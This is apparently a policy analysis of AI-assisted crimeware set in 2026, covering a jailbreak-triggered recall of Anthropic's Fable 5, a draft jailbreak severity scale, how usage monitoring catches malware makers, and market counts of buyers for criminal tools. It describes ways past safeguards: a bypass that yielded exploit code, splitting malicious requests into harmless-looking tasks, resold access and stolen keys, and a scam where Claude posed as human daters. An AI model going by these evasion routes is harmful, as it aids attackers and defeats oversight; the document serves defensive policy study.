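In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over how much a single jailbreak should count. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. In a test of turning Firefox flaws into working exploits, with some of the browser's defenses removed, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

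Outside specialists had mixed views at the launch. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades", useful for slowing attackers down but unlikely to stop those with time and resources. Others complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post with some connection to security. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes an early public claim of a jailbreak, which Anthropic rejected.

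A different finding, reported by researchers at Amazon, led to the recall. Their way past the safeguards had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of the report, Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

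Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, but there was a serious case for acting quickly. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which the AI Security Institute had judged capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold. Within three days of the release, the government knew of a way past those safeguards and could not be sure how much it allowed. If it allowed more than the examples in the report showed, makers could have collected exploits during the investigation and sold them afterward, and nobody could have recalled the exploits once they were on the market. The government could reverse a suspension, and it later did.

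Anthropic's main objection was that the technique had given attackers nothing new. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic also argued that developers could hardly release anything if finding one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

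GPT-5.6's release the following month supports the company's second argument, because testers had found universal jailbreaks in that model's safeguards, a more serious failure than the one Anthropic described. The comparison with weaker models is also convincing for the outputs in Amazon's report, since a maker who could get the same code from Haiku 4.5 had no reason to jailbreak Fable 5 for it. But the comparison doesn't by itself show what else the technique could have produced. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and bypassed only the safety margin, which blocks requests that are probably harmless. The exploit demonstration doesn't fit that description well, because Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 classify exploit writing as high-risk.

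Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but the company didn't say how many. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but it didn't report how many hours the testers spent or how often they succeeded. The government allowed some US organizations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

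The 99% figure describes one known technique, so it is weak evidence about q for a maker who finds another. In OpenAI's testing, for example, the best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 initially let the model solve 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and further safeguards reduced that to zero. The AI Security Institute still found other universal jailbreaks in every round.

Anthropic has since changed the disputed restriction. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, it said it would let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It also reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

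### Grading a jailbreak by what it unlocks

During the dispute there was no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic had started work on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in July it published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

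- *Capability gain*, the advance on existing tools, scores a maximum of 4 for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0.
- *Breadth*, the range of tasks the technique works on, scores zero if it works on only a single vulnerability.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
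- *Discoverability* gets full marks if the technique is public and can score zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower.

This works reasonably well when every attacker has to jailbreak the model. Capability gain compares the jailbreak with the baseline, ease of weaponization affects each maker's chance of success, and discoverability affects how many makers can try. Resale changes what low scores mean. Suppose one person spends months on a secret technique that works on a single flaw and gets a reliable exploit. The technique could score 4 for capability gain but zero for breadth and little or nothing on the other two axes. Those low scores show that few people could repeat the jailbreak, but customers who buy the exploit don't have to repeat it.

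Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the rating for a single dangerous output, even from a narrow technique, which could correct this. The exploit above would probably qualify. A program that hides other malware from antivirus products, like GTG-5004's, is a less clear case. It might be only moderately better than its competitors and involve no remarkable discovery, yet it could be useful to every ransomware seller on a forum. The list of reasons for raising a rating is open-ended, so an assessor could raise it for such a program but wouldn't have to.

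Resale also affects the capability score. Under the draft, assessors should lower this score when a jailbreak produces many faulty outputs, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the ones that work. But a maker who sells the tool has to do this only once, and the customers receive the working version. The draft also gives more weight to help for experts than to help for novices, yet GTG-5004 seems to have been a near-novice who used a model to produce ransomware for other criminals. A low score would still be right if similar ransomware was already easy to buy. Otherwise, the maker's lack of skill is no reason for a low score, because the relevant comparison is with what the customers could have obtained.

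One remedy would be to grade a jailbreak's output separately from the technique, estimating how many people could use the output without the model and for how long. The two grades would call for different responses. A developer can fix a widely repeatable jailbreak by updating its classifiers. But if the jailbreak has already produced an exploit, it is more urgent to tell the company whose software has the flaw, so that it can release a patch before the exploit spreads.

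Anthropic was still using the scale's terms in September, when it reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That finding covers only the top of the scale. A narrow jailbreak that had already produced one marketable tool could be rated lower, unless the assessors knew about the tool and decided to raise the rating.

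## Estimating what usage monitoring catches, and when

A model whose per-query safeguards work as designed can still help a maker whose requests look harmless one at a time. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that someone in Iran was using free Claude accounts to build malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well once the person broke the work into small web-development tasks. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who met similar refusals and got ChatGPT to write building blocks instead, many of them harmless in themselves. Usage monitoring is meant to detect the project by looking at such requests together. If the tool is going to spread, it matters a great deal whether the project is detected before the maker finishes.

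### How monitoring connects the pieces

Monitoring across requests needs stored data and some way to tell which prompts come from the same person. An account is the simplest link, but investigators use others. Anthropic tied a second group of accounts to a Chinese surveillance contractor through shared infrastructure. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a malware maker who spread the work over many short-lived ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's system for detecting cyber abuse found the activity anyway, though the company didn't explain how.

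The 30-day retention rule, which began with Fable 5 and now also covers Fable 5.2, limits how far back an investigator can look. An investigator who notices the last request of a two-week project can still read the first, but a two-month project is never all in storage at once unless an automated system has flagged the earlier parts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that flagged data can be kept longer than 30 days.

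### How well a user's history helps

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a detector detects misuse better when it reads a user's past requests. They generated 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity that strong models would refuse and weak ones could not answer. An attacking program built on a small open-weight model split each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a strong model and worked out an answer from the replies. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. Splitting the questions raised this to 51%. The gain on cybersecurity was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly.

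The detectors then had to distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of similar questions that models answer freely. Brown and colleagues scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They tested Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, and Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model.

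| Detector | What it reads | AUC on jailbreaks | AUC on split-up tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, as released | One prompt | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard, trained on these attacks | One prompt | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard, trained on these attacks | A user's history | Not reported | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One prompt | Not reported | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's history | Not reported | 0.86 |

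For the tests with histories, the team simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. The system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and the detector read them together before labeling the user harmful or harmless. History helped the larger model far more than the smaller one, so this kind of monitoring will probably get better as models improve. But false alarms rose significantly for every detector when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

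The share of makers that the detector catches depends on how many false alarms the company will accept, so an AUC of 0.86 does not mean that it catches 86% of them. Makers are also rare, so false alarms can far outnumber the makers caught. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million accounts belong to makers, and that a detector flags half of the makers and 5% of everyone else. It finds 50 makers and flags about 50,000 harmless accounts, or 1,000 for each maker. A company couldn't reasonably ban people on that evidence alone. The detector may do better on real traffic, because the harmless users in the benchmark asked about sensitive subjects and most customers don't.

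The benchmark also assumes that the company can trace all of a person's requests to one identity. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could use several accounts, but they argue that doing so takes time and money and may itself look suspicious.

### From a flag to a ban

Because false alarms are common, a flag usually starts a review. At Anthropic, investigators work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they were. They then ban the accounts and use their findings to improve the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Some leads come from outside partners or public sources.

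One flagged request can expose a reselling operation, though banning its accounts may change little. In a case from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. Concerned by the content and a link to a military institute, Anthropic investigated and found that the request came from a platform that resold access to Claude to dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts that month, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told other AI companies and governments, but the operator had access again within days.

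Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find them. The count doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many accounts misused this way the company missed.

### Whether the ban comes in time

Suppose that each day of work on a tool carries a chance d that the company detects the maker and stops the project. For a project that takes T days,

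chance of detection in time = 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ

If d, the daily chance of detection, is 10% (a figure invented for illustration), monitoring stops a 14-day project in time about 77% of the time and a 3-day project about 27% of the time. If detection can happen at any moment, at an average rate of 0.1 per day, the figures are 75% and 26%.

The chance that a maker gets a finished tool out is then q(1 − d)ᵀ, where q is the chance that the maker gets past the per-query safeguards. The table shows the chance that at least one maker finishes a tool, using the earlier illustrative value of 0.005 for q.

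| Makers who try | No monitoring | Monitoring, 3-day project | Monitoring, 14-day project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 31% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 97% | 68% |

Monitoring therefore adds a lot of protection against slow projects, unless very many people are trying, and not much against quick ones.

These figures could be too optimistic for two reasons. First, review takes time. If two days pass between a flag and a ban, only flags from the first 12 days of a 14-day project come in time, and the chance of stopping it falls to 72%. For a 3-day project, it falls to 10%. Second, the daily chance of detection is unlikely to be constant. A detector that depends on a user's history has little data at the start, so a short project may be even less likely to be caught than the formula suggests.

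The third, and probably most important, is that a ban doesn't delete the maker's files. Someone who loses an account on day 10 may be able to continue from day 10 on another. If each ban only delays the work by three days, 14 days of work at d = 10% result in an average of 1.4 bans and a total delay of about four days. The 77% applies only if the company can recognize the same person when they come back, or if the ban makes them give up.

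The published cases suggest detection can be slow. According to Anthropic, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks. The politically motivated hacker mentioned earlier used stolen keys for a month. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes someone who misused Gemini for phishing and exploitation over several weeks. If detection took 25 days on average, d would be about 4%. Monitoring would then stop a 14-day project before it finished about 44% of the time, and a 3-day project about 12% of the time.

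This estimate is very rough and could be too high or too low. Stolen keys are probably harder to detect than ordinary accounts, and companies choose notable cases to publish. On the other hand, these cases leave out everyone the companies never found. A better estimate would need the dates of each maker's first harmful request and ban, but providers seldom publish both.

### What late detection still achieves

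Banning a user after the first sale does not remove the copies already sold. Anthropic saw the same limit in a case unrelated to crimeware. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards, for Mali's state intelligence service. Banning the consultant disrupted further design work but did not affect the platform already in use, which ran locally and used its own AI models.

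A late ban can still cut off updates, which matters most for someone like GTG-5004, who seemed unable to fix the product without Claude. A company that finds malware in a conversation, even if it does so late, can also share *indicators*, such as the internet addresses the malware contacts or the traces it leaves on a computer. Security products can then look for every copy, including those already sold. OpenAI shared indicators with industry partners in the October 2025 case, and Anthropic published lists of them with many of its 2026 cases.

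ScopeCreep falls between early and late detection. Its maker had hidden the malware in a fake version of a popular video game add-on and put it in a public code repository. OpenAI banned the accounts and got the hosting company to remove the repository. Some samples had already appeared on a public scanning site, but OpenAI saw no evidence of wide distribution. The project was still small enough for a single takedown to make a real difference, whereas a tool with hundreds of paying customers would have no single point to target.

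Indicators work less well against someone who can change the tool quickly. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated had set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Bans and indicators therefore work better together, because indicators make the current version less useful and a ban makes the next one harder to produce, at least until the maker finds another model.

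How quickly indicators are shared also matters. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted as far back as December 2025, so some indicators may have gone unpublished for nine months. Partners may have received them sooner, because the company also shares intelligence privately.

Monitoring can also help the police, since conversations with a model may reveal a lot about the user. Anthropic found that two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that one member was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic contacted government authorities, industry partners and victims. Whether such information leads to an arrest depends largely on where the suspect lives, and the companies' case studies cover bans in much more detail than prosecutions. Unlike a ban, an arrest could stop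 the maker from starting again elsewhere.

### Services that need the model for every customer

Monitoring works much better against a criminal service that sends each customer's request to a model hosted on the AI company's computers. A ban cuts off every customer at once, as with the French agency's fake news sites, and the service keeps producing evidence for as long as it operates. If the chance of detection is 10% each day, the service has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of running for 90 days without being caught.

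Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot of this kind, which other scammers used to write messages for dating apps. In a larger operation in 2026, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people users could match with, although the studio advertised them as human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, by Anthropic's count. A classifier could find little evidence of fraud in a single conversation, because the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. But the scheme needed Claude for each new message from a persona, so banning the studio's accounts interrupted the fraud.

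Some malware depends on a hosted model too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, a program first seen in September 2025 that requests code from Gemini while it is running and uses the reply to download further malware. The prompt would probably look harmless to anyone who didn't know where it came from. If every copy used the same API key, Google could disable this step in all of them by closing one account. Google suspected that HONESTCUE was still an experiment by one person or a small group.

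A ban on a service lasts only until the operator finds new accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes ten days on average and replacement takes three. The service then runs about 77% of the time, so the bans prevent less than a quarter of its use. If the company recognizes the returning operator within a day on average, the service runs only 25% of the time. Recognizing a returning operator quickly may therefore prevent more use than detecting them a little sooner the first time.

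New accounts are fairly easy to find. Sophos researchers saw sellers on criminal forums offering API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and their posts quickly attracted interest. Microsoft's Storm-2139 case involved a similar trade in access to altered AI services. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic soon moved to a second pool.

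Resold access also makes detection harder. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A maker's requests would be a small part of such a history, and Brown and colleagues' detectors raised more false alarms under that condition. With a stolen key, most of the history comes from an innocent business. The company can revoke the key, but the thief may have others.

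An operator can also switch to another company's model. Google found that one criminal AI service that claimed to run its own model relied on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified, as SecurityBrief UK reported, but the service may have continued on the other products. After the bans, the developer of the platform for virus researchers changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

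### What monitoring misses, and what it costs in privacy

Besides the use of open-weight models, monitoring usually misses what happens to a tool after its maker copies it out of the conversation. In the October 2025 case, OpenAI could not independently verify what the criminals did with the code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that threat actors increasingly used several models for one operation, so each company hosting a model may have records of only part of the operation. Sharing indicators between providers helps, but only after one of them has noticed something.

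The loss of privacy falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. To find a few makers, a company stores everybody's prompts, which may include medical records, legal advice or unreleased source code. Anthropic limits access to the data it keeps under the 30-day rule. Its staff cannot read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Even so, many customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that they found it difficult to use models that require data retention.

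Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed ways to reduce this drawback. Under Anthropic's plan for customer-controlled storage, automated systems check for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, and the customer's own staff review the flags. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that also looks for patterns across interactions and was being tested that August. OpenAI would receive only the category and severity of an alert. It could act on the alert, and the customer could choose to share the content to appeal.

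Anthropic's version should work well for a bank whose key is stolen or whose employee is dishonest, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It would do little if the customer were the maker, so it depends on Anthropic choosing carefully who is eligible. Under its own version, OpenAI keeps more power to act against a dishonest customer, but its staff would have to judge a suspected maker without reading the code, which would be hard with dual-use software.

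Exempting the wrong customers from data retention is a real risk. The platform for virus researchers used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users were asking, and they continued to reach Claude through such services after the bans. Retention therefore seems easiest to justify for accounts whose owners the company knows little about, and for models capable enough that a finished tool would be worth selling. Letting a well-known business control the storage of its own data sacrifices less detection and protects more people's data. Neither arrangement does much about a tool that can be made in an afternoon, because the maker may finish before there is any pattern to find.

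## Counting the users of tools that are sold or rented

The harm a finished tool does depends heavily on how many people use it. The earlier examples used invented numbers of users, and real numbers vary enormously. A typical malware listing on the anonymous online markets of the 2010s seems to have had about four buyers, while police counted more than 14,500 buyers of one spying program. Most of the good evidence is several years old and concerns tools that people wrote without AI, but an AI-assisted maker would enter the same kind of trade.

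### How exploit kits divide the work

To attack people through a web page, criminals have to write exploits for browsers and their add-ons, bring visitors to the page, and make money from the infected computers. An exploit kit lets different people do these jobs. Its author writes the exploits and sells or rents them to customers, who choose the malware and find the visitors.

Customers could also pay someone else to supply visitors. In *Manufacturing Compromise*, Grier, Ballard and colleagues describe a traffic service that paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and sent the visitors to Blackhole, the leading kit in 2012. Screenshots of Blackhole's control pages suggested that it infected 9–14% of visitors. At those rates, the service paid at most about three cents for the traffic behind each infection. This estimate is rough because the prices and infection rates come from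 different sources.

Grier and colleagues measured the wider trade in spring 2012. They started with about 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous sites. They collected more than 10,000 distinct malware files from these addresses and a public list of kit pages, then ran each file in an isolated system to identify it. The attacks delivered at least 32 families of malware.

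About 28% of the sites that sent visitors to an attack led to the Blackhole kit and 10% to Incognito, while no other kit had more than 4%. According to the paper's summary, nine kits accounted for 92% of the malicious addresses, but that figure seems to include direct links to malware files, which the team could not connect to any kit. In the detailed results, the team traced only about 47% of the sites to a kit.

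These shares don't measure how many customers a kit had, because the domains that hosted the exploits stayed active for a median of only 2.5 hours and one busy customer could use many of them. The malware a kit delivered is a better clue. Blackhole delivered nine of the 17 families that drew the most traffic, which suggests it had many separate customers. Incognito might have had dozens of customers even though 92% of the domains leading to it delivered the same program, SpyEye, because criminals could buy SpyEye too.

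### From servers to operations

*Driving in the Cloud* (2013) gets closer to a count of users. Nappa, Rafique and Caballero tracked 488 servers running exploit kits over 11 months and tried to work out which ones belonged to the same organization. They grouped servers that shared a domain, parts of a web address, a malware file or a malware icon. Their main method produced 172 groups, which they called operations. A more cautious method produced 256, and adding another clue to the main method reduced its 172 groups to 108.

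About two thirds of the operations used a single server and ended within about a day. The others used several servers and lasted a median of 5.5 days, with some continuing for months. The count combines several kits. It includes only servers the team could find, mainly through two public lists, so the true number of users was probably higher.

The study also gives a rare count of customers, for a fake antivirus program called winwebsec. Affiliates spread the program, each receiving their own version and earning money for installing it. The team found versions for 108 affiliates on one server. This may slightly overstate the number of people, because elsewhere three affiliate numbers shared a web address and evidently belonged to the same group.

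Shutting down servers did little to reduce the number of users. The median server lasted 16 hours, but operators could rent a replacement cheaply, and 60% of the servers were with cloud hosting companies. The researchers sent abuse reports about 19 servers that had survived for at least a day. Twelve reports got no reply, and the servers stayed up for another 4.3 days on average. One hosting company's customer refused to act unless the researchers, who were using a pseudonym, identified themselves.

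### Counts from police and court cases

Police can sometimes count customers more directly by finding the seller's customer records or tracing payments. Two of the best-documented cases involve remote-access trojans, programs that let someone secretly control another person's computer.

Blackshades let its users read files, record keystrokes and turn on the victim's camera, typically for $40 a copy. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney And FBI Assistant Director-In-Charge Announce Charges* that at least several thousand people in more than 100 countries had bought it and had infected over half a million computers. Investigators found roughly 6,000 customer profiles, according to the security news site Dark Reading. Revenue gives a rough check on these counts. Blackshades took in more than $350,000 between September 2010 and April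 2014, enough for about 8,750 copies at $40 each if it sold nothing else. One of its creators later admitted distributing malicious software, the same office reported in *Co-Creator Of “Blackshades” Malware Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015).

Imminent Monitor was cheaper, at $25, and sold to more people. Eurojust (2019), the EU agency that coordinates cross-border prosecutions, put the number of buyers at more than 14,500. Officials said its users had stolen personal data from tens of thousands of victims, according to CyberScoop's *Australian and European police shut down access to popular criminal hacking tool*.

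More recent figures are available for rented phishing services, which provide fake login pages and the systems behind them. Antipov (2026), in *1800 преступников. 15 тысяч кампаний в месяц. 35 стран жертв*, reported that Kratos, a phishing network targeted in an international operation, had 1,800 criminal users running 15,000 campaigns a month against victims in 35 countries. Police seized more than 200 of its servers. If all the users were active, they ran an average of about eight campaigns each per month.

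Figures from other takedowns are harder to convert into a number of users. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that EvilTokens, an AI-assisted phishing service, charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Slashdot's *Microsoft Helps Take Down Massive Automated, AI-Powered Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* (2026) reports that the service compromised more than 12,000 inboxes in over 10,000 organizations. A month after the EvilTokens takedown, Microsoft acted against three more platforms, which had enabled over 750 million messages to Microsoft customers since January, according to Greig (2026) in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*. Since one user can send a million messages, that total could represent a few hundred users or many thousands.

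The table puts these cases together, with a dash for a missing figure.

| Tool | Form of sale | Buyers | Active users | Victims | How counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackshades | Copies at $40 | About 6,000 | Perhaps 1,900 (estimated) | Over 500,000 computers | Customer profiles, seized domains and FBI investigation |
| Imminent Monitor | Copies at $25 | Over 14,500 | – | Tens of thousands | Police and prosecutors' statements |
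| Kratos | Phishing service | – | 1,800 | In 35 countries | News report on the police operation |
| EvilTokens | Subscription, $500 a month | – | – | Over 12,000 inboxes | Microsoft's account of the takedown |
| Exploit kits, 2012–13 | Licenses and rentals | – | 108–256 operations (estimated) | – | Researchers grouped 488 servers |
| Winwebsec | Affiliate program | – | Up to 108 affiliates | – | Researchers found one version per affiliate |

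### Why buyers are not the same as attackers

The resale formula multiplies the number of users by the harm each one does. Using the number of buyers instead will usually overstate the harm, because some buyers never attack anyone with the tool. They may lose interest, fail to get it working or be unable to trick anyone into installing it.

The best clue to the size of this gap comes from Blackshades. *Blackshades RAT leads to 97 Arrests in 16 countries* (Warner, 2014) reports that the FBI seized more than 1,900 domains being used to control victims' computers. If each active user had one domain, about a third of the 6,000 customers were active. This estimate is very rough. Some users probably had several domains, which would make the true share lower, while others may have stopped before the seizure or managed without a domain.

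Activity among the real users is also uneven. Half a million infected computers averages about 83 per customer profile. Prosecutors accused one customer of stealing account information from more than 400 people and another of spying on dozens. Police arrested 13 of Imminent Monitor's most prolific users, fewer than one in a thousand of its buyers. The average harm per user may therefore describe very few users, though multiplying it by the number of users still gives the right total.

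Imminent Monitor appears to have had far fewer victims per buyer (under seven). Its users may have been less active, but the two counts also measure different things. A computer can be infected without anyone taking data from it, and one person may own several computers.

A buyer with few victims can still do serious harm. Australian police identified 201 buyers in their country, about half of them through PayPal records, according to the digital rights group EFF. ACCCE (2022), a police-led center against child exploitation, reported that 14.2% of the Australians who had paid with PayPal, or roughly 14 people, had domestic violence orders against them. Some of them may have wanted to spy on just one person, for whom the consequences could be terrible. An estimate that measures harm only in stolen money or infected computers would leave out almost all of this harm.

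Buyer counts also build up over time. Imminent Monitor was on sale for about six years, so it gained roughly 2,400 buyers a year, compared with about 1,700 for Blackshades. Calculations of yearly harm should use yearly figures like these, plus any earlier buyers who are still active, rather than the total from the press release.

Adding up the customers of different products may also count many people more than once. Prosecutors said both of the Blackshades customers described above were also using other malware. Taking one tool away from someone who already uses several, or giving them another, may make little difference to the harm they do.

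### How many buyers an ordinary product gets

Police are much more likely to organize an operation across 19 countries against a product with thousands of customers than against one with four, and researchers find widely used tools easier to study. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how many customers an unknown seller can expect.

For ordinary products, the most useful data come from *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018), which analyzed listings on eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, using software to categorize them. The researchers could not see sales directly, so they counted buyer feedback. This gives a minimum number of sales, because some buyers leave no feedback and others leave one comment for a large order.

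The paper reports the median price and median revenue for each category. Dividing the revenue by the price gives a rough estimate of the number of sales for a typical listing, which can be compared with the average.

| Category | Listings | Sellers | Typical sales per listing (estimated) | Average feedback per listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 310 | 162 | 4 | 8 |
| Remote-access trojans | 105 | 65 | 4 | 7 |
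| Exploits | 115 | 75 | 3 | 12 |

The averages are two to four times the typical values because a few listings sold much better than the rest. The difference is even larger among sellers. Across all the criminal components and services in the study, most of which turn stolen data into money, just under 10% of sellers earned 80% of the revenue. These 174 sellers each made between $7,355 and about $1.1 million.

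Four sales per listing probably understates a tool's reach, because several sellers may offer the same program and one seller may list it more than once. Two ransomware products, for example, accounted for much of the malware trade. Some of the most important business also takes place outside these markets. Van Wegberg and colleagues note that the markets don't suit subscriptions and affiliate programs, and that rare, valuable exploits sell privately. This report has no comparable data for rented services, so it isn't clear whether Kratos, with its 1,800 users, was typical or exceptional.

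Still, these problems can't account for the whole gap between four buyers and 14,500. For a new seller such as GTG-5004, the ransomware maker who relied on Claude, a reasonable starting guess is fewer than ten customers, with a small chance of hundreds or thousands. GTG-5004's cheapest offer was $400, whereas the median malware listing in the study cost $5.45. An advertised price isn't evidence that anyone paid it.

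### Why sellers limit copying

A seller loses a potential sale when a buyer passes on a copy. Sellers of exploit kits responded much as ordinary software companies do. Eshete, Alhuzali and colleagues found in *EKHUNTER* that kits could include software to enforce the license, and that some customers paid extra to use a kit on more than one domain. A year of Blackhole cost about $1,500. Phoenix, a rival, raised the price of a single-domain license from $400 in 2009 to $2,200 within about two years.

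Renting out a tool makes it even harder to copy and gives customers a good reason to keep paying. Blackhole's author charged customers up to $500 a month for a preconfigured server, support and updated exploits.

These limits keep out people who can't or won't pay, but the seller can use the income to provide help that lets people with little skill use the tool. A free copy from a stranger doesn't come with that help. Blackshades, for example, employed a marketing director, a website developer and a team of customer service representatives.

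A seller's control over customers also gives police a weakness to exploit. After the operation against Imminent Monitor, Eurojust said that people who had bought the program could no longer use it, which suggests that their copies depended on the seller's systems. If a seller has kept this much control, police may be able to disable every copy already sold, which an AI company's ban can't do. Customer records and payments can also lead police to the buyers.

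Sellers' limits don't always hold. Eshete and colleagues obtained the source code of 30 exploit kits by watching security researchers' mailing lists for two years, so a good deal of code had escaped its sellers' control, through leaks and other routes.

### Whether openly sold tools are any good

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), by Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, argues that criminal goods sold on open markets are often of poor quality. Buyers can't check quality beforehand or complain to the police if cheated, so they pay only low prices, which drives away sellers of good products. Anyone with a highly profitable tool would also do better to use it, or share it with trusted partners, than to sell it cheaply to strangers. If this is right, counting advertisements greatly overstates the threat.

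Some later evidence fits the argument well. Van Wegberg and colleagues describe the exploits on the markets they studied as generally low in value, and they found no offers for three of the 13 components that criminal businesses typically need. The malware listings brought in about $58,000 over the whole period, while the FBI put ransomware profits at more than $1 billion for 2016 alone. The researchers reasoned that if people could assemble a ransomware business from parts on sale, trade in those parts should have grown much faster. Van Wegberg's later dissertation similarly concluded, according to the technology magazine Computable, that would-be criminals did not yet often buy ready-made technical tools on anonymous markets and still faced considerable barriers.

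But Herley and Florêncio described chat-room markets where buyers had little protection. Newer markets made cheating harder by holding payments until delivery and publishing reviews. Subscriptions also help, since a disappointed customer can leave after a month. And Blackshades clearly worked, though it cost only $40. The argument is more convincing for one-off sales by unknown sellers than for established products with support and a reputation to protect.

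The median malware listing earned about $23. A maker who spent 40 hours getting past a model's safeguards for that return would earn less than 60 cents an hour, so even modest safeguards should discourage makers who understand the market from trying. They would do much less to deter someone who expects to sell a tool as successful as Blackshades, or who plans to use the tool personally and sees sales as a bonus.

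### When only a few tools succeed

Under the resale formula, strong safeguards reduced harm by only 0.7% against 1,000 makers, because one working tool was enough to supply the whole market. The market data suggest that most tools have almost no users, which makes safeguards look considerably more effective.

Suppose only some working tools become hits, and a single hit supplies everyone who wants a tool. The chance that a maker produces a hit is then q multiplied by the share of working tools that become hits. The values below are invented for illustration and exclude the few users that other tools reach.

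| Working tools that become hits | Chance of at least one hit, q = 0.5 | Chance of at least one hit, q = 0.005 | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | almost 100% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | 39% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 95% |

If one working tool in 100 becomes a hit, 1,000 makers with one working tool each are no more dangerous than 10 makers whose tools always become hits. Safeguards help by reducing the number of working tools that could become hits.

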